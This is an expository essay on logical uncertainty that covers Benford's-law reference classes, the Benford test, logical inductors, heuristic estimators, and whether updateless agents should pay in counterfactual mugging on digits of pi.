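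"Powers of some number" is also too broad a class. Every power of 10 begins with 1, because its logarithm is a whole number. According to *Benford's Law and Continuous Dependent Random Variables* (2013), if each term of a sequence is the previous term multiplied by a fixed ratio, the fractional parts of the terms' logarithms spread evenly if and only if the logarithm of the ratio is irrational. A similar exception can occur inside a sequence that otherwise seems to follow the law. The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* considers a sequence of enormous numbers in which the *n*th number is a power of 10 whenever *n* is. Those terms certainly begin with 1, so the post gives them a probability of 1 of doing so and gives the other terms a probability of log 2.

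Knowing the leading digit of a nearby power puts yours in a narrower class. If the power just before yours begins with 1, it is between 1 and 2 times a power of 10. Yours is three times as large, so it is between 3 and 6 times that power of 10 and cannot begin with 1. Yours is nine times as large as the power two places earlier, so if that one begins with 1, yours also does about 85% of the time. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (2018) finds a strong dependence of this kind between the leading digits of consecutive powers of each number from 2 to 9, even where the overall frequencies are close to Benford's law.

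The value of the bet varies greatly with the class:

| Reference class | Share beginning with 1 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers up to 999 | 11.1% | +$24.44 |
| Whole numbers up to 1,999 | 55.6% | −$37.81 |
| Whole numbers, averaged over stopping points | 24.1% | +$6.26 |
| Powers of 3 | 30.1% | −$2.14 |
| Powers of 3 just after one that begins with 1 | 0% | +$40.00 |
| Powers of 3 two places after one that begins with 1 | 84.8% | −$78.72 |
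| Powers of 10 | 100% | −$100.00 |

Some reference classes are easy to reject. If you know that your number is a power of 3, you should not treat it as an arbitrary whole number, and you can use a neighbouring digit only if you know it. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a general rule, which they use in the Benford test, a standard for algorithms that guess mathematical facts. The class should be simple, and no quick calculation should pick out a part of it where the leading digits have different frequencies. If a class meets both conditions, you are unlikely to do better with another.

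Whether a class passes depends on what you can calculate. The class of powers of 3 with ordinary exponents fails for anyone with a calculator, who can multiply each exponent by log 3 and pick out exactly the powers that begin with 1. For someone who has to answer immediately without a calculator, the class may pass, and then 0.301 is a sensible credence even about 3<sup>1,000,000</sup>. The frequency is a fact about the powers of 3, but you are justified in using it for a particular exponent because you have no usable information that sets that exponent apart.

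For 3↑↑↑3, everyone is in that position. Garrabrant and colleagues say the only reasonable quick answer is to treat the number as a power of 3 and give "the first digit is 1" a probability of log 2. I find this persuasive as a default, but less secure than the Benford frequency itself.

 

The tower also belongs to a narrower class, the powers of 3 whose exponents are themselves powers of 3. OEIS's *Initial digit of 3^(3^n) (A055777(n))* offers only a conjecture that this class follows Benford's law. Of the first 88 numbers in the class, 38 begin with 1, or about 43%, and at that frequency the bet would be worth about −$20. The 1s come in runs, however, which makes the excess weaker evidence against Benford's law. Each number is the cube of the one before, so if one begins 1.001, the next begins 1.003 and the one after that 1.009. One run has six 1s. A credence of 0.301 about the tower therefore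 relies on an unproved assumption that being a tower makes no difference to the leading digit. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar assumption about their own sequence of towers and say that it seems likely.

### When someone else picks the exponent

If the prize rises from $40 to $44, the bet breaks even at a credence of 44/144, or about 0.306. With Benford's weights, your expected gain is about 65 cents, so a calibrated reasoner would accept.

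But suppose the proposer has a calculator and you do not. They can offer the bet only when the leading digit is 1, and such cases are easy to find. The powers of 3 with exponents 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 all begin with 1, and you would lose $100 on each. Calibration doesn't protect you here, just as it didn't against the predictor that asks only about even digits of pi. The proposer doesn't have to be dishonest, since someone who liked round numbers might have picked the same four exponents.

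Even a slight suspicion that the proposer picked the exponent because the digit is 1 can make the bet unfavorable. If *s* is your credence that this happened, your credence in 1 should be *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.301, which passes the break-even point once *s* is above about 0.65%. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, paying remains worthwhile under much more suspicion because the reward is so large. If *s* is instead your credence that the predictor picked a digit that lets it collect, the expected value of paying is $4,950 × (1 − *s*) − $100 × *s*, which is positive until *s* reaches about 98%.

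A reader of Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* objected that a predictor who knew the digit beforehand could reliably extract money. The reply was that the predictor is not trying to win and that its decision to run the game does not depend on the game's details. This reply assumes the problem away, whereas in an ordinary bet you would need evidence about how the proposer chose the bet.

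You could instead choose your credence to limit your worst-case penalty. MacFie distinguishes this worst case from betting "against nature", where questions are drawn from some fixed distribution. Suppose your penalty is the square of the gap between your credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A credence of 0.301 in "the digit is 1" risks a penalty of 0.49, while a credence of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the digit is. If you care only about the worst case, you should therefore assign 0.5 to every yes-or-no question you cannot answer exactly. MacFie regards this result as trivial, and it discards all the information in Benford's law.

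A random draw works better. Nesov suggests treating the position of the digit in pi as a random variable, which makes choosing the position a perfect analogue of a coin toss. You can do the same with exponents by agreeing on the terms and then drawing an exponent at random from 1 to 1 billion. Exactly 301,029,995 of those exponents give a leading digit of 1, so the chance of losing is 0.301 and the bet really is worth about 65 cents to you. Even someone who knew the leading digit of every power of 3 would give this probability before the draw, because only the exponent is uncertain. Drawing a different exponent would not have changed any mathematical fact.

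The chance of a leading 1 depends on the range from which the exponent is drawn. Among the first ten powers of 3, only 19,683 begins with 1, so drawing an exponent from 1 to 10 gives a chance of 0.1. A proposer who can set the range, or see the result before deciding whether to offer the bet, can still exploit what they know.

You can also supply the randomness yourself. Morrison (2012), in *The Multiplication Game*, describes a casino game in which you and the casino each choose a whole number without seeing the other's. The casino wins if the product begins with 1, 2 or 3, and you win on the other six digits, at even odds. The casino can choose its number at random so that the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The product then begins with 1, 2 or 3 with probability log 4, about 60%, whatever you choose. If you choose the same way, the casino can't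 do better than that. With whole numbers, both of you can only approximate this strategy, but as closely as you like.

The strategy works because multiplying by such a number turns the clock hand by a random amount, so its starting position no longer matters. In the $44 bet, you could ask to multiply the proposer's power of 3 by a random number of this kind and bet on the leading digit of the product. The chance of a 1 would then be log 2, whichever exponent the proposer picked.

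If the exponent isn't drawn at random, some unfairness remains even when the proposer is honest and knows no more than you do. Suppose a hundred people take the $44 bet, each with a separately drawn exponent. About 70 will win, and the average gain will be near 65 cents. If all hundred bet on 3<sup>1,000,000</sup> instead, they will each lose $100. Their credences may have been reasonable, but no one's gains offset anyone else's losses, and repeating the bet would never even things out.

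Choosing a harder fact removes the informed proposer, since nobody can pick 3↑↑↑3 for its leading digit if nobody can find out that digit. But then nobody can settle a bet on it either. The predictor in a thought experiment may know the digit anyway, and then whether the bet is fair again depends on how the predictor chose the question.

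## Procedures that learn probabilities for mathematical statements

To choose a reference class for the first digit of 3↑↑↑3, somebody had to notice that the number is a power of 3 and judge that nothing else about it mattered. If an algorithm could do this for every mathematical statement, people facing a logical coin could take their odds from it instead of arguing about reference classes. Such algorithms exist. Researchers have proved a good deal about how their probabilities behave in the long run, but a bet on a logical coin concerns one fact at one time.

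### The Benford test

Garrabrant and colleagues built the Benford test on a sequence that grows extremely fast. The *n*th number is written as 3, then *n* arrows, then another 3. One arrow means exponentiation, so the first number is 3<sup>3</sup> = 27. Each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation, so the second number is 3↑↑3, or 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents with that many threes.

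Now number all the sentences in the language of set theory, and let *s<sub>n</sub>* be the number of the sentence "The first digit of the *n*th number is a 1". An algorithm *M* takes the number of a sentence and returns a probability. It passes the test if

*M*(*s<sub>n</sub>*) → log 2 ≈ 0.301 as *n* → ∞.

For sentence number *N*, the algorithm must also answer within a time limit based on a function *T*(*N*), which can be as large as 3 followed by *k* arrows and then *N*. That limit is enormous, but *k* is fixed while the number of arrows in the sequence keeps rising, so calculating the digits directly eventually takes too long.

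The test relies on two unproved assumptions. The first is that the first digits in this sequence follow Benford's law. The second is that no program running within time *T*(*N*) can pick out a part of the sequence where 1s are more or less common than usual. Garrabrant and colleagues don't think the first assumption matters much, because any other sequence that grew fast enough and obeyed the law would work.

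A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the algorithm. The harder task is to pass a general version, which covers every "irreducible pattern". This is an infinite list of sentences, each provable or disprovable, that behaves like a series of tosses of a coin with probability *p*. To check this, let any program *K* bits long select sentences from the list, and let *r* be the share of provable ones among the first *m* it selects. There must be a constant *c* for the whole list such that

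|*r* − *p*| < *c* × *K* × √(ln ln *m*) / √*m*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Leaving out *c* and *K*, the permitted gap is about 0.12 for 100 sentences and 0.0016 for a million. A real coin would almost surely stay within such a bound for some *c*. Longer programs are allowed a larger gap, since there are so many of them that some will select an unusual set by luck.

### How an algorithm passes it

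Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm searches for a good reference class by brute force. Given sentence number *N*, it does the following:

1. It lists the candidate probabilities 0, 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1.
2. It lists the programs of up to log *N* bits that accept the sentence within the time limit. Each program defines a class to which the sentence belongs.
3. For each candidate *P* and each pair of programs *X* and *Y*, it goes through the sentences that are in both classes, stopping at the first one it can't prove or disprove in time. If it has settled *Q* sentences and a share *F* of them are provable, the pair's score is the length of *X* or |*F* − *P*| × √*Q* / (length of *Y* × √(ln ln *Q*)), whichever is larger.
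4. For each *Y*, it finds the *X* that gives the lowest score. The highest of these scores, over all *Y*, is the candidate's total.
5. It returns the candidate with the lowest total.

A candidate therefore does well if, whatever class *Y* someone uses to challenge it, there is a simple class *X* whose overlap with *Y* has about the right frequency.

To see why this works, let *Z* be the program that recognises the sentences in the Benford test, and consider a candidate very close to 0.301 with *X* set to *Z*. For any *Y*, the overlap consists of the Benford sentences that *Y* selects, and in an irreducible pattern their frequency stays within the permitted gap. The candidate's total therefore stays below some fixed number *C*, however large *N* becomes.

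Now take a wrong candidate, such as 1/9, and let *Y* be *Z*. If *X* is at least *C* bits long, its length alone makes the score at least *C*. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and for each of them the frequency in the overlap tends to 0.301, which is 0.19 away from 1/9. Before dividing by the length of *Z*, a gap of 0.19 gives a score of about 1.5 when *Q* is 100 and about 117 when *Q* is a million. Even after the division, the score eventually exceeds *C*, so the algorithm rejects 1/9. The same argument shows that, for any chosen distance, the algorithm rejects every candidate farther than that from 0.301, as the limit requires.

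"Eventually" here means after a very long time. Anyone who ran the algorithm today could settle only two sentences in the sequence, those about 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, because nobody knows the first digit of 3↑↑↑3. Neither number begins with 1, so the observed frequency of 1s would be zero out of two.

The algorithm has another weakness, which Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing makes its probabilities obey the usual axioms, even with unlimited computing time.

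### Sentences as shares

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues get both properties from a single condition on betting. They treat each sentence as a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Prices change from day to day, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems. By day *n*, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

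Traders are programs that take all the prices, including that day's, as input and place orders. A trader must produce its strategy for day *n* in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never makes it switch abruptly from buying to selling.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share each day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on, it gains 50 cents a day without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say such a trader exploits the market. In general, they value a trader's holdings in every world the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time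 trader can exploit.

The logical induction criterion is weaker than the standard in the sure-loss argument, which ruled out a credence of 0.5 in a false claim about a digit's parity because someone who had computed the digit could win money. A trader with the 10,000th digit of pi written into its program can still win money from a logical inductor, but only a limited amount. The criterion also gives some protection when an opponent chooses the questions, since no one who picks them by a polynomial-time method can make unlimited profit at bounded risk. It gives no protection against a predictor that can compute digits that no such trader can compute.

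### How the prices are found

The construction lists every polynomial-time trader and makes copies of each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It then combines all the copies into one trading firm, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so only finitely many traders are active at once.

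Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Consider a rule that raises the price of every share the firm would buy and lowers the price of every share it would sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, which keeps its total gains below $1.

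If a trader on the list could exploit the market, some budgeted copy of it could too. The firm would then receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gain, while all the other copies together could lose the firm at most $2. The firm's total gain would therefore be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 ceiling. So no trader on the list can exploit these prices.

### What a logical inductor learns

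Every sentence's price converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent: theorems cost $1, refutable sentences cost $0, and no sentence costs more than one it implies. Useful odds for a logical coin therefore have to come from prices on days before the digit is known, because in the limit the true parity costs $1 and the false one $0.

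Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem about those earlier days. Suppose a fast program lists sentences, each of which is provable or refutable, and a fraction *p* of them are true. Suppose also that no polynomial-time method, even one that watches the prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list where that fraction differs from *p*. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* tends to *p*. If the price repeatedly fell well below *p*, a trader could buy on those days, holding only a few unsettled shares at a time. A fraction *p* of the shares it bought would pay $1 each, so its profits would grow without limit.

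The main example is the statement that a distant digit of pi is a 7. A polynomial-time trader could compute the *n*th digit by day *n*, so Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too quickly for such a trader to compute the digits in time. If no trader can predict those digits, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* tends to 0.1. Once a particular statement is proved or disproved, its price moves to 1 or 0.

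The inductor also learns how statements are related before it learns which are true. If exactly one of several statements must be true, as with "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even", their prices on day *n* add up to nearly $1 when *n* is large enough.

Good odds of this kind can look miscalibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the parity of one late digit of pi determines whether the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false. An inductor learns to give each sentence a probability of about 50%. But if the cluster of 10,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 11,111 sentences are true. If the next cluster is false, the share of true sentences so far drops to 10% or less. This share can keep swinging forever, and it matches the inductor's probabilities only when it passes through one half.

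### One fact on one day

All these theorems describe what happens as *n* grows, so they place no condition on the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices on day 23 to zero, because traders can gain only a finite amount from a finite number of bad days.

Waiting long enough is no solution, because nobody can calculate in general how long that is. Suppose a computable rule gave, for any theorem and any level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. You could then test whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that broke the rule. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1. But no algorithm can decide in general which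 sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no such rule exists.

Early prices depend on details of the construction that have nothing to do with mathematics. Suppose that on day 2 only the first two traders on the list are active, neither has traded before, and both are interested in the sentence "this digit is odd". At a price of *x*, one orders 0.8 − *x* shares and the other orders 0.2 − *x*, where a negative number means a sale. Adding up the copies with different budgets, the first trader on the list has weight 1/2 and the second has weight 1/4. If the trader that favours 0.8 comes first, the firm's orders balance when

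½(0.8 − *x*) + ¼(0.2 − *x*) = 0,

which gives a price of 0.6. If the other trader comes first, the price is 0.4.

In MBlume's game, where the stakes are equal and the break-even credence is one half, the order of the list would therefore determine whether you should pay. Even the figure of 0.6 assumes an exact balance, but on day 2 the algorithm accepts any prices at which the firm gains no more than 25 cents. Any price from about 0.19 to 0.95 qualifies, and the algorithm takes whichever its search reaches first. The exact weight matters less with Nesov's original stakes, since paying is worthwhile at any weight above 1/101.

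These differences shrink as more traders join and more theorems appear, at least for sentences in a long, unpredictable sequence. But choosing a policy using an early inductor's prices requires specifying a day and a particular construction, and the logical induction criterion gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.

### Estimates from arguments

People often estimate the probability of a single mathematical claim by reasoning about the claim itself, without a long record of similar ones. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn this practice into a formal method. They start from the default rule that if you know of no connection between *A* and *B*, you multiply their probabilities to get the probability that both hold. If somebody points out a connection, you revise the answer.

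One of their examples is the question of whether the equation *a*<sup>4</sup> + *b*<sup>4</sup> = *c*<sup>4</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers. Fix *a* and suppose *b* is no larger. Both sides of the equation must then lie between *a*<sup>4</sup> and 2*a*<sup>4</sup>, a range that contains *a*<sup>4</sup> whole numbers. Exactly *a* of these have the form *a*<sup>4</sup> + *b*<sup>4</sup>, and about 0.19*a* are fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is about

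*a* × 0.19*a* / *a*<sup>4</sup> = 0.19/*a*<sup>2</sup>.

For very small *a*, the range contains no fourth powers, so the calculation must round 0.19*a* down to a whole number. It also treats different values of *a* as independent, which gives a 2.8% probability of at least one solution.

Further arguments change the figure. When *a* is 6, for example, the only fourth power in range is 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401. Subtracting 6<sup>4</sup> leaves 1,105, which is not a fourth power, so that case contributes nothing. Christiano and colleagues go on to make these corrections:

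| Argument added | Estimated probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with *a* = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are denser at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the probability to about 0.01%. Fermat proved in the seventeenth century that no solution exists.

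The same method can go badly wrong. For cubes, it gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but again there is none. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, so the chances that the method treats as independent all depend on a few small cases. Christiano and colleagues state that the percentages allow for coincidence but not for the possibility that someone will find a connection like this.

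"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) uses the term "heuristic estimator" for a program that would take a statement and a set of arguments and return a best guess. The estimator should behave like an ordinary expected value, respect proofs, and ignore both irrelevant arguments and the order in which arguments arrive. It should also presume independence unless given a reason not to. The paper reports that no known estimator met all these requirements, and its best attempt for logical circuits sometimes produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

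A logical inductor does not fill this gap, because it would not raise a statement's probability when first given a good heuristic argument for it. It could, however, learn to give such arguments weight after they had predicted well.

Later work has added more requirements. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman examines how estimators for circuits can respect proofs while adding up correctly. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run, since the price on day *n* approaches the inductor's expectation of the price at a later date.

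An advantage of using a heuristic estimate for a logical coin is that it is about the fact in question. It also shows how hard it is to choose a "before", because each row of the table gives a credence that would be reasonable for someone who had considered only those arguments. Whoever selects the arguments can also steer the result. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, you estimate that the sum of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, is 0. Someone proves that one of them is +1, so you raise your estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and a valid proof has moved your estimate further from the truth.

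### Prices that depend on a false statement

So far the question has been how much weight to give the world where the digit is odd. To value a policy, you also need to know what happens in that world. The figure of $4,950 for paying assumed that the predictor would certainly hand over the $10,000.

The natural way to get this from a logical inductor is to use a conditional price, which is the price of "the digit is odd and the predictor pays" divided by the price of "the digit is odd". If these prices are 45 cents and 50 cents, the conditional price of payment is 0.9. If the first price is 5 cents instead, the conditional price is 0.1, and the policy of paying is worth only 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450.

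Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when the condition is consistent with the axioms, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the axioms with the condition added. But if the condition is refutable, adding it makes the axioms contradictory. Once the refutation appears, no world is left in which to value traders' holdings, so no trader can gain without limit and any conditional prices satisfy the criterion. The ordinary prices don't constrain the conditional prices either. If the refutable condition is "odd", its price and the price of "odd and the predictor pays" must both approach zero, but their ratio can still behave in any way.

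The same gap appears in the bets. To bet on payment given an odd digit at a conditional price of 0.9, a trader buys one share of "odd and the predictor pays" and sells 0.9 shares of "odd". The sale exactly covers the cost of the purchase. If the digit is even, both kinds of share are worthless and the bet is void, so no trader can earn money by correcting the absurd price of 0.9 or lose money by insisting on it.

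Mathematicians often reason sensibly about false assumptions. In 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, they could have said that its failure would imply the existence of certain unusual curves, even though a false assumption logically implies every statement. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor's prices might be similarly reasonable before a false assumption is refuted, but they have not proved this.

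### The choice between $5 and $10

The forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can make a program get a very easy decision wrong. Every day, the program must take either $5 or $10, and its only goal is to get money. It uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it will get if it takes the $5 and how much if it takes the $10, then takes whichever has the higher estimate.

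Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the program will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The other traders are too poor to move the prices much, so the program compares $5 with roughly $0 and takes the $5. The trader's bets then turn out as follows:

| What the program does | Bet on the result of taking $5 | Bet on the result of taking $10 |
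|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 | Correct, so the trader loses nothing | Void |
| Takes $10 | Void | Wrong, so the trader loses money |

Only the outcome in the first row ever happens. The trader keeps its money and makes the same bets the next day, and the program goes on taking the $5. These prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, since no trader can exploit them. The claim that taking the $10 yields nothing is false, but the program never takes the $10, so the claim is never tested.

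The post discusses making the program experiment by occasionally taking each option at random. The rich trader would then sometimes lose its bet about the $10, and the program would learn to take the $10 nearly every time. But experimenting is dangerous if one of the options is a disaster. It can also lead the program to learn the wrong choice when a predictor is involved. Suppose the program gets a large reward whenever a predictor, who knows only as much as the program does, expects it to take the $5. An unexpected experiment doesn't change the prediction, so taking the $10 always appears to earn a little more. The program therefore settles on the $10 and loses the large reward.

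One reader of the post suggested making the market give every option at least some small probability. Another replied that this would not work, since the trader loses money only if the program actually takes the $10. A third pointed out a simpler solution to the original example: if the inductor gives a price of $1 to everything already proved and its prices respect simple logical relations, those prices will imply that taking the $10 yields $10. That works when such a proof can be found, but the inductor was meant to handle decisions where it can't.

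Neither remedy works well for a logical coin. Once you have proved that the 10,000th digit of pi is even, you can also prove both "if it is odd, the predictor pays" and "if it is odd, the predictor does not pay", so you can no longer use proofs to decide which to believe. Nor can anyone make that digit odd now and then, the way a programmer can make a program occasionally take the $10. You could play the game with other digits and see what happens when one of them is odd, but you would still need a reason to think that the 10,000th digit belongs in the same class.

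## Whether to keep the odds one had before knowing the answer

Suppose you think a late digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even, so paying the predictor $100 if asked looks like the better policy. Then you calculate the digit, find that it is even, and the predictor asks for the money. An updateless chooser would still pay, though it now knows that the digit could not have been odd.

### The successor-program argument

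Slepnev's argument for paying, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, concerns an AI that has to write another program. The new program will play counterfactual mugging with a late digit of pi, and it will have time to calculate the digit before it answers. Its author cannot calculate the digit, but receives any winnings and bears any losses. The argument has four premises:

1. A good decision procedure always does what it would have committed to doing.
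2. Making a commitment is equivalent to writing a successor program.
3. In this game the author has only one bit to choose, which is whether the program pays when the predictor asks.
4. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

The bet is worth $4,950 at a credence of one half, so the author should choose "pay". The program will then hand over $100 even if it has a proof that the digit is even. If a good reasoner does what it would have committed to doing, an AI that writes no successor and calculates the digit itself should also pay.

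Slepnev concludes that a reasoner who bets on digits of pi seems to need a "logical prior", an assignment of weights to mathematical possibilities that it never revises, no matter what it proves. Slepnev finds this startling because the reasoner might then have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

In the discussion of the argument, Slepnev suggested that it might only show how strange it is to represent uncertainty about mathematics with probabilities. But an author who declines to have a credence about the digit still has to write the program one way or the other, and has less guidance in doing so. Writing "refuse" has the higher expected value only if the author's credence in "odd" is below 1/101.

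### A program that looks up the digit

Nesov objected that the program's author has more than one bit to choose. You can refer to a fact without knowing it, so the author can write "calculate the digit, then act according to the result". A good strategy can therefore depend on a mathematical fact that the program will calculate later, just as it can depend on any other later observation.

A participant in the thread under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* replied that the predictor's request already reveals the digit. In Slepnev's game the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even, so a program that receives the request has nothing left to look up. Writing out all four programs confirms this:

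| Program | Result if odd | Result if even | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the digit is | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit is even | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the digit is odd, the predictor rewards the program for what it would have done with an even digit, so the program's instructions for an odd digit never matter. Slepnev at first thought Nesov's point destroyed the argument, but later changed his mind. Nesov accepted that there was only one bit to choose, but thought the program's author should choose "refuse", for a reason concerning which worlds exist.

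### Doing what you would have committed to

One reader of Slepnev's post wanted a proof that people who always act as they would have committed to act fare at least as well as everyone else. Another replied that no such proof is possible, because any behaviour might be punished, including this one. A defender of the principle called it much better than the alternatives, though not provably ideal, and gave a plausible exception, which is when you know more than the predictor does.

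Nesov doubted that commitment was necessary, since if you will be able to think just as well later, you can leave the decision until then. Committing early helps if you will have less time or computing power later, or if you need to convince someone who could not follow your later reasoning. Dai's answer works for Nesov's game as well as for the bargain they were discussing. Suppose that today, before you can calculate the digit, the predictor offers to replace you with a program that will pay. By your current credences, the replacement has an expected value of $4,950. If you accept, your way of making decisions has led you to replace it, and if you refuse, you need a decision theory that justifies refusing.

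A commenter on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) raised a rival standard of consistency from philosophy. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them. It foresees that it will refuse to pay, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Dai replied that this chooser would still change itself beforehand, if it could, so that it would pay, which means it does not endorse itself. The commenter answered that treating a wish for commitments as a defect seems to beg the question.

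This disagreement is hard to resolve because it involves two questions. Slepnev thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow. In the essay *Coherent Care*, Demski similarly distinguishes between using decision theory to advise someone already facing a choice and using it to design a procedure that will face one. Slepnev's argument is very strong on the design question, because the programmer doesn't know the digit and does hold a good bet. Someone who has already calculated the digit has no such bet, so for them the argument depends entirely on the premise that they should act as they would once have committed to act.

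Demski thinks design is the better way to understand a decision problem, partly because an agent is a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, and judging each decision alone ignores what makes them one agent. A person who calculates the digit and then refuses can reply that their purpose never changed, because they always wanted money and have now found out which choice gets it.

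### Worlds that turn out not to exist

Nesov's reason for refusing starts from how updateless choice normally works. The chooser begins with a fixed collection of possible worlds. An observation shows the chooser where it is in that collection, but not what the collection contains. After the coin lands tails, the heads world is still in the collection and is worth as much as before. But if the chooser calculates that the digit is even, it learns that the collection never contained a world with an odd digit. The policy of paying, which looked worth $4,950, turns out to have been worth −$100 from the start.

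One reader challenged this distinction by imagining a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the answer. Nesov replied that the feeling was irrelevant, because a box may be full in some possible worlds and empty in others, while working calculators show the same digit of pi in all of them.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because in Nesov's own coin game the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of reality. Anyone who pays in that game already does so for the sake of a world that barely exists physically. The digit case differs because the other world is inconsistent as well as absent. It isn't obvious why the inconsistency should matter to someone who could not have detected it when choosing a policy.

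Accepting the objection also has the strange consequence that being able to learn the digit worsens a reasoner's prospects, whichever way the digit turns out. Before anyone calculates the digit, a payer can expect $4,950. A reasoner who will calculate it and then refuse to pay gets nothing if the digit is even, and nothing if it is odd, because the predictor foresees the refusal. Nesov noticed the same pattern in Dai's bargain between two agents with different goals, and wrote that it "doesn't sound right". Nesov then suggested that knowledge makes one party stronger and the other weaker, but withdrew the suggestion. Both Nesov and Dai admitted that they no longer knew how to decide such problems.

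Nesov also objected to what a logical prior assigns weights to. Slepnev had described the weights as degrees of caring about mathematical statements. Nesov called this a type error, because statements only describe structures, and an agent should care about the structures. "The digit is even" and "the digit leaves no remainder when divided by 2" are different statements about the same thing, and an agent shouldn't care about it twice. If the digit is even, "the digit is odd" describes no structure, so there is nothing for its weight to apply to.

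One might try to find real structures to assign the weight to by being unsure which axioms are true. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt like this, which failed because it confused uncertainty about which logical theory one is in with uncertainty about the result of a computation. No model of arithmetic makes the 10,000th digit of pi odd, so being unsure about the axioms does not supply a structure in which it is.

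The complaint applies to a reasoner who has finished the calculation and still pays, because only that reasoner has to treat the weight as a kind of concern for the other world. It doesn't apply to whoever writes the successor program. That person is betting on a calculation that nobody has done yet, for a payoff in actual dollars, and doesn't need to care about an odd world.

Other games could give a player a real-world reason to pay. When Slepnev defended paying by saying that about half of logical coins land heads, Nesov answered that this meant cooperating with players of other games, which was against the rules of the thought experiment. Over 100 games on different digits, a payer would lose about $5,000 and gain about $500,000, all in the actual world, whereas in a single game on one even digit, a payer loses $100. Nesov suggested restating the problem to specify which games are in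 scope, and Slepnev agreed.

### How much mathematics to forget

Dai asked whether someone who should act as though they did not know the millionth digit of pi should do the same for the first digit, or for 1 + 1 = 2. The question is awkward because even a tiny probability can justify paying if the reward is large enough. Someone whose logical prior gives one chance in a million to 1 + 1 being something other than 2 should pay $100 to a predictor who would have given them $100 million in that case. To rule out such payments, the prior must assign probability 1 to some mathematical facts, and someone has to choose which ones.

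Slepnev tentatively proposed setting the odds by what the designer knows. An AI's first opportunity to make commitments comes when a programmer writes it, so it may be uncertain about whatever the programmer was uncertain about. Any competent programmer knows that 1 + 1 = 2, but few know the millionth digit of pi. However, if two programmers write the same code and one of them happened to look up the digit the day before, one program will pay and the other will refuse, for a reason that has nothing to do with the game. A commenter on Slepnev's post worried that two updateless agents might fail to cooperate merely because somebody had fixed their priors at different moments. The reply was that preferences fixed at a particular moment are at least consistent over time. That is true, but consistency doesn't make them any less arbitrary. The proposal also doesn't cover humans, who have no programmer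 whose ignorance could set the odds.

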